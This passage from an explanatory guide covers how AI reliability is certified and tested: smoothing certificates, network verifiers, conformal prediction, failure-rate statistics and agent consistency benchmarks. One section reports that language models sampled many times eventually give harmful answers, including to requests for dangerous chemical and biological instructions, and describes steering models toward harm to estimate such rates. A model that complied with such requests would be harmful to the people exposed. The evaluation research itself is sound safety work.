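Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

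The proof uses the least favourable classifier that fits the observed votes. With two labels, this classifier splits the space of images with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the leading label's share of the votes can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − *d*/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, the share starts at 99%. It is at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and at least 63% at a distance of 1. The guarantee ends at 1.16, where the share could fall to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

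The developer can't calculate p_A exactly, so they estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. The certificate therefore uses a cautious lower estimate and holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%. Using more copies makes a wrong certificate less likely or the certified radius larger, but takes more computation.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

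| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Stronger noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a customer who runs the original classifier to save time has no guarantee. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a certified answer on a new photograph can still be wrong.

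### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Smoothing changes the classifier to make a proof possible, whereas a verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network without changing it. Many verifiers start from the range of allowed inputs and compute, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network can produce.

A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, shows how. Each input is 0.5 but may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the developer wants to prove that the output stays above 0.7. The first layer computes *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*, then sets *v* to zero if it is negative. The output is *u* − *v*.

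The verifier first calculates that *u* lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *v* lies between 0 and 0.2 after the replacement. The output must therefore be at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is correct but too low to prove the claim, because it combines the smallest *u* with the largest *v*, and no single pair of inputs produces both.

A better verifier tracks how each value depends on the inputs and splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is at most *b*, then *v* is zero and the output is *a* + *b*, which is at least 0.8. If *a* is larger than *b*, the output is (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is also at least 0.8. These cases cover all possible inputs, so the claim holds.

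Each undecided unit like *v* can double the number of cases, so fifty of them could produce about 10¹⁵. This growth explains why the program in the earlier example ran out of time on some photographs. Verifiers tighten the bounds to avoid most of these splits, and developers can train networks so that the bounds start out tighter.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe compares such programs every year. In July 2026, 13 verifiers took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a claim to prove or refute, and a time limit that averaged a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

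These figures don't mean that 94% of the claims a buyer cares about can be verified, because participants propose the problems and vote on which to include, and experts tune their verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams that year had to choose their settings before they saw the final problems, which limits the tuning but doesn't remove it. A simple verifier in the 2026 contest, meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, solved 46%.

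The largest network in the main track had 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it appeared in only 18 problems. Many other networks had a few thousand parameters. Those in the language problems had about 4,000, whereas large language models have many billions.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate gave 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck gave none. The true numbers could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They can reject a false proof only when another verifier produces a valid counterexample. The organisers would like verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

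Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and different software can round differently. A network may therefore satisfy a claim in exact arithmetic but violate it slightly when it runs. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. This makes the results repeatable, but a customer with another version could still get a different answer in borderline cases.

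### Conformal prediction

Two of the competing verifiers, NNV and n2v, can switch to conformal prediction when a network is too large for a proof. This method gives an average-case guarantee without requiring knowledge of how the model works, so developers can apply it to models of any size.

Suppose the phone company uses a model to send each request to one of eight departments. The developer takes 99 past requests that weren't used in training and looks up the right department for each. It scores each request as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department, so a higher score means the model did worse. The developer then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.8. For a new request, the system lists every department with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 0.2. The list includes the right department at least 90% of the time.

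This works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted error rate α, the developer takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This guarantee, called coverage, holds even for a bad model, but a bad model gives long lists, and a list of all eight departments is useless even though it always contains the right one.

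The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the old and new cases was equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. When the company launches a new tariff, customers start asking questions unlike the earlier 99, and the true rate can drop well below 90% while the system keeps producing lists as before. An attacker also breaks the assumption by choosing requests because the model handles them badly.

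Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all customers. If one request in ten comes from a small business, the lists could be right for 45% of those requests and 95% of the rest. Developers can calibrate separately for each important group if they have enough cases from it. The 90% is also an average over the samples of past requests that the developer might have drawn. With a sample of only 99 requests, an unlucky draw can leave the true rate at 85%.

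A developer can test robustness by applying the method to random changes within the allowed range and bounding the output for most of them. The result is useful evidence about random disturbances such as sensor noise, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker searches for changes the bound doesn't cover.

### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

A proof covers a mathematically defined range of changes, and buyers have to check whether their own conditions fall within it, which they often don't. For example, if a cloud darkens every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by 10 levels out of 255, the ℓ2 distance is about 15, or 13 times the smoothed classifier's radius of 1.16. The classifier may well handle the darker picture, but the certificate provides no evidence that it does. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022)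 describes versions of smoothing that allow more change in some directions than in others, which helps only if the developer knows which directions matter.

Developers can instead define the range by a physical cause. In one set of competition problems, the claim is that an indoor robot's object recognition gives the same answer when its camera moves. The movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. The camera will probably move more than 0.01 mm whenever the robot drives. Renault's documented conditions allow a part to shift by 5 mm, which is 500 times that distance.

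Certificates are more useful when a system has few inputs. Another set of problems involves small networks that check whether a controlled machine will stay safe. Two to six numbers describe the machine's state, and the verifier has to prove the claim for every state within set bounds. A proof can then cover the machine's whole operating range, as long as the equations describe the real machine well enough.

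Language is much harder because sentences that are close in wording may not be close in meaning. "Cancel my plan" and "don't cancel my plan" differ by one word and need opposite responses, while two requests with no words in common can need the same one. For the competition's language problems, researchers work around this by rewriting a sentence in several ways, turning each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box that contains all of them. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. There are two such classifiers, one for people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions. A new rewording can still fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers.

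A robustness proof for a classifier shows that it keeps the correct label when its input changes within set limits. A similar proof for a chatbot would require a definition of a helpful or truthful answer that is precise enough for a program to check, and nobody has one. Developers can prove narrower claims, such as that a filter's decision doesn't change as long as each input value stays within a given range, but such a proof isn't evidence that the chatbot's answers are true.

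### Proofs about ordinary software

Ordinary software often has requirements that a program can check, such as never reading memory that doesn't belong to it. Proving that software meets them used to take years of expert work. The core of the operating system seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Many libraries already come with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to try to crash it. The pipeline compiles the library and its test into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. It automatically generates the claim that this program does not crash on any input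 under 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the claim for the repaired version.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read them, because Rocq accepts only valid steps. People do have to trust Rocq, the mathematical description of the processor and operating system, and the claim. The work covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes that random testing would be unlikely to reach.

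Lim and colleagues object that the claim is often too narrow. A fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. They construct a small library that opens a file, reads part of it and closes it. Its fuzz test reads only once, and the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file goes 16 bytes past the end, an error the proof seemed to rule out. They propose tests that cover every permitted order of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. The resulting claims are harder to prove, because the order and number of calls can vary without limit.

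For developers of AI products, the most useful programs to verify are probably those that check an agent's actions against written limits, such as €50 in refunds per customer per day. A developer could try to prove that the phone company's program never approves more than this, whatever the assistant sends it. The objection from Lim and colleagues applies here too. If the proof covers only one refund at a time, the assistant could still exceed the daily limit by paying the same customer twice.

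## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Most requirements on an AI product are too vague to prove mathematically, so developers run tests and count the failures. A clean record can mislead, because a product that fails once in 1,000 requests still has a 61% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. Anyone who claims a failure rate therefore has to work out how high the true rate could be, given the test results.

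### The 3/n rule

Suppose that every test fails with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the other tests. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

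| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | about 474,400 |

The last row is the severe-error rate that one company advertised for its hospital software. A single failure raises the number of tests needed by almost 60%.

In the phone company's contract, the developer promises at most 1 severe failure in 1,000 requests, and auditors check 5,000 conversations a month. If they find no severe failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 0.6 in 1,000. If they find one, the limit is 0.95, which still supports the promise. If they find two, it is 1.26, so that month's audit neither supports nor disproves the promise.

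"95% confidence" means that a product failing at exactly the claimed rate would pass the test only 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Products that are better than claimed often fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the claimed rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would need to be about 28 times lower than claimed.

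The developer also has to set the number of tests in advance. Suppose it plans 299,600 tests but extends the run to 474,400 if it sees one failure. A product whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer makes five separate runs and reports only one with no failures, the chance of passing rises to 23%, so a buyer should ask how many runs there were.

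### How far driverless cars would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the US research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to cars. It treats each mile as a test and compares driverless cars with human drivers in the United States in 2013. The times in brackets assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
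|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The figures in the bottom row are so much larger because the test has to tell two similar rates apart and allow for cars that sometimes fail. The test also gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. For a car that is only 5% safer, the distance needed to test the death rate rises to 215 billion miles.

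Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show before release that driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Even their figures are optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A large fleet in service collects miles much faster, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

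### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some aircraft systems have far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years on average.

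Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement may not save developers time. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

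Redundancy could reduce the testing a failure-rate claim needs, but only if developers can show that the redundant programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 input in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because testers would have to wait for the joint failures. AI developers face the same problem when they have several agents check each other's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates understates how often they all fail.

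Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Later authors credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. AI developers' claims about assistants are usually much weaker than a claim of one failure in a billion flights, and a developer can run many copies of an assistant at once. Developers can therefore often run enough tests to support these claims, and the quality of the tests matters more than the number.

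### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything the developer knew before testing. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor uses this knowledge to state how probable each failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with the test results. When the tests produce no failures, however, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities.

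The version of conservative Bayesian inference that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* needs only two judgements from the assessor: the lowest failure rate they consider possible, and how confident they are that the product already meets a strict engineering goal. The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities supports the claim least while still fitting those judgements.

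After a run of tests without failures, the product in the least favourable set either exactly meets the goal or just misses the claim. Suppose the phone assistant's developer wants to claim at most 1 severe failure in 1,000, and is 90% confident before testing that the product meets its goal of at most 1 in 100,000. The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A product that exactly meets the goal has a 99% chance of passing 755 tests in a row, and one that just misses the claim has a 47% chance. The first figure is 2.1 times the second, so 755 tests are enough, compared with 2,995 under the 3/n rule.

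In general, if θ is the starting confidence, ε the goal and *p* the claimed rate, the developer needs about

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

tests without a failure. A starting confidence of 50% leads to about 2,970 tests, almost the same as the 3/n rule, and 10% leads to about 5,190. Zhao and colleagues get the same pattern for cars. If a company is 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

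Most of the reduction in testing comes from the developer's starting confidence, so a buyer should examine it. A developer who started at 95% confidence would need no tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on the record of similar systems and on safety components simple enough to verify, such as one that brings a car to a stop. For an AI assistant, such a component could be a proven program that limits refunds. A high starting confidence is hard to justify for a language model without a component like this, because there is little record of how often similar models have met a failure-rate goal.

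A failure adds more to the required testing under this method than under the 3/n rule. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that the car's failure rate is higher than claimed. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however many tests the product passes.

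### Do the tests resemble real use?

Both calculations assume that each kind of input appears in testing as often as it does in real use. Engineers call these real-use frequencies the operational profile. Suppose that 5% of the phone company's real requests are refunds to foreign accounts, and that the assistant mishandles one in ten of them but handles everything else correctly. Its true failure rate is 5 in 1,000. If only 3 of 3,000 test requests are foreign refunds, the assistant has a 73% chance of passing all 3,000, and the developer would then claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

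A supplier's long failure-free record may not predict how software will perform for a customer whose inputs differ only slightly. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes software that stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the supplier's records but occasionally appears in a new customer's data, though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

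Conditions that nobody recorded also matter. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Related tests count for less

The calculations also assume that one result tells the tester nothing about the next. Before release, the phone assistant's testers run 5,000 requests in the original wording and in four rewordings, which gives 25,000 answers. An assistant that misunderstands a request in one wording will probably misunderstand it in others. If *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ the correlation between their results, the answers are worth roughly

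total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 25,000 answers are worth about 8,300. If none of them is a failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.36 in 1,000, three times as high as the 0.12 that the raw count suggests.

The effect can be larger. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the correct standard error is more than three times the one developers usually report. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if testers repeated the test, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the correct standard error is three times the reported one, 9,000 answers carry no more information than 1,000 independent ones.

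Memory is another source of dependence between test results. An agent that stores a wrong account number on Monday may fail every related task that week. For software with memory, Ladkin proposes treating everything from start-up to shutdown as a single test and starting each test from the same state. A thousand tasks in one session may therefore count as one test for an agent with a long memory.

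### Changed systems and imperfect graders

A test record applies to only one version of a system, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every bug fix. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much the old record still counts. In their example, the first version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The new version can need more miles than the first because the company's strong starting confidence applied to the first version, and for the new one it has only the weaker belief that it is no worse.

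Testers also have to notice every failure. At two minutes per answer, doctors would need almost 10,000 hours to check 299,600 answers from a medical assistant, so a developer will probably use a program or another language model as a grader. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the developer needs twice as many tests. If it misses one type of failure completely, such as a wrong dose in a fluent summary, more tests will not reveal it.

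In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, and that the results were then limited by how far the grader and the test software could be trusted. Large automated tests of language models have the same limit. A developer can estimate how many failures the grader misses by having people check a random sample of the answers it passed, but the 3/n rule applies to this sample too. If people check 3,000 passed answers and find no failures, up to 1 in 1,000 of all the passed answers could still be failures, which is too many to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

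### Fixed benchmarks and wider populations

A developer who reports 90% accuracy may mean 90% on the questions in the test or 90% on all questions of that kind. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. A reliability claim usually needs generalised accuracy, because customers will send requests that were not in the test.

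The phone company's two assistants show the difference. Both get 90% on the 100 test requests, but A always fails on the same ten and B fails at random. After five runs of all 100 requests, the usual formula gives these 95% margins of error:

| | On these 100 requests | On all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | none | ±5.9 points |
| Assistant B | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |

A gives the same results each time the company repeats the old requests, so the company can narrow the margin for A only by writing new ones. For B, repeating the old requests works as well as writing new ones.

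NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer couldn't conclude that the higher-scoring model would do better on similar questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. One set contained word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on the word problems when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from question to question.

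Keller and colleagues obtain these figures from a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. This method gives narrower margins than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions about the data. Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and the customer's requests may differ from them.

The usual margins of error are also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and uses a 20-question benchmark as an example. If an agent answers all 20 correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, but the exact calculation behind the 3/n rule shows the agent could still fail on up to 14% of such questions.

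### Estimating rare failures of language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

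Generating ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They changed the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. Together they count as 100/2,000 = 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model and finding no failures would show only that the rate is at most about 6 in 1,000.

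Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per question and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for rates far below 1 in 10,000. The estimate can also be much too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original sometimes does. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have. Each estimate applies to one wording of one question, and the researchers found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

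Developers also need to know about questions they haven't tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest to larger sets of questions. The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the method forecasts 10⁻² for 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

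The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests of the riskiest question, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to anticipate problems that are likely to appear after release, but they are too rough to support a promise of at most 1 failure in 100,000. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

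Two methods from 2026 split the path to a rare failure into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before, so four stages with a 1 in 10 chance each give an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and use more of the remaining samples to continue the beginnings that look most likely to end in failure. All the answers come from the original model, so the developer doesn't have to build an unsafe version, but choosing which beginnings to continue requires access to the model's internal activity.

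## Stress tests under ordinary variation and faults

Ordinary requests rarely involve broken tools, outdated documents or garbled messages, so a product can pass thousands of tests drawn from them without developers learning how it handles these problems. Developers use stress tests to create the problems deliberately. These tests imitate the variation and faults of normal use rather than the most damaging change an attacker could make.

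### Corrupted images and new test sets

Researchers first standardised these tests for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs altered in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and compression, at five strengths each. Newer networks made fewer errors on the altered photographs than older ones did, but mainly because they were better at recognising unaltered photographs. Their accuracy fell about as much as the older networks' did when the photographs were altered.

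Accuracy can also fall on undamaged photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifiers that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, so the old test was useful for choosing a classifier but overstated its accuracy on new photographs.

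Improving how a classifier handles one kind of change may not improve how it handles another. The research centre CSET funded and summarised a Stanford study of more than 500 models that identified animals, cancers or types of land use. The researchers used five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of very different data, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate) and resistance to attack. Almost every change to training improved only one of them. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration.

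The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a broader task. It raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. Developers therefore need to test each property they claim, and a higher test score may not mean better performance in use.

### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran several kinds of stress test on AI agents, using two benchmarks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

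Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested it with five paraphrases of each task, with changed data formats and tool names, and with faults in its tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules. These tests produced twelve scores between 0 and 1.

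| Dimension | Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Each task succeeds every time or fails every time |
| | Mix of actions | Successful runs use each type of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Successful runs take the same steps in the same order |
| | Resources | Every run takes the same time, money and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Broken tool calls don't lower accuracy |
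| | Environment | New formats and names don't lower accuracy |
| | Prompts | Paraphrases don't lower accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Every success gets higher confidence than every failure |
| | Brier score | The agent is certain of every success and every failure |
| Safety | Compliance | No task involves a broken rule |
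| | Harm severity | Any broken rules do no harm |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions to get the overall reliability score. They report safety separately because a rare disaster might have little effect on an average.

### Consistency over repeated runs

To calculate outcome consistency, the researchers find the share *p* of runs that succeed on each task and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents are each 60% accurate. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The second solves every task 60% of the time, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

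An agent that always fails also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the project's results, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent solves 71.1% of tasks but has a consistency of only 0.71.

Estimating consistency from only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true consistency is 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They split three to two in 62.5% of cases, which scores 0.04. They split four to one in 31.25% of cases, which scores 0.36, and all agree in 6.25%, which scores 1. The average score is therefore 0.2.

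In general, a true consistency of *c* gives an average score of *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K* over *K* independent runs. A buyer can estimate *c* from a score by calculating (*K* × score − 1)/(*K* − 1). The tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after this correction. The project leaves its scores uncorrected because it wants to describe the runs it observed, but a buyer who wants to predict future runs should correct them.

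The project has already corrected a different mistake. Its first formula gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. Four readers noticed the problem, and the final paper uses a new formula. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still gives the old one, so anyone comparing scores has to check which formula produced them.

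Even with the correct formula, Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied because servers round numbers differently under different loads. A product that uses random word choice could be less consistent.

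Agents were more consistent in which types of action they used than in the order they used them. Suppose the phone company's assistant looks up the account, checks the policy and pays a refund on one run, then checks the policy before looking up the account on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The different order may not bother the customer, but it makes the assistant harder to audit.

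### Success on every attempt

Another measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. It is stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them contain no failure. So pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, while pass@4 is 100% and ordinary accuracy is 83%. A developer could quote any of these figures for the same record. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few runs this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

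By late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still had no model released after May. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer, on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The 544 questions form 136 families of four similar questions. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

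| Model | Accuracy on one attempt | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt, but 29 points behind when models must succeed on all 16 attempts. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which the researchers count as failures. Without refusals, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

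If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it usually fails the same questions every time, as Assistant A did with foreign refunds. On a single question, its pass^4 is 97.5%, almost equal to its accuracy. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

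These results suggest that the best models have become very consistent on simple questions. They are weak evidence about agents, because the models had no tools and each task was a single exchange. The researchers also kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, so the scores don't estimate the failure rate on everyday requests. When GPT-6.2 Astra used less reasoning before answering, its score on all 16 attempts fell by 18 to 20 points. A developer who claims consistency therefore has to state how much reasoning the model was allowed.

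### Rewording and changed formats

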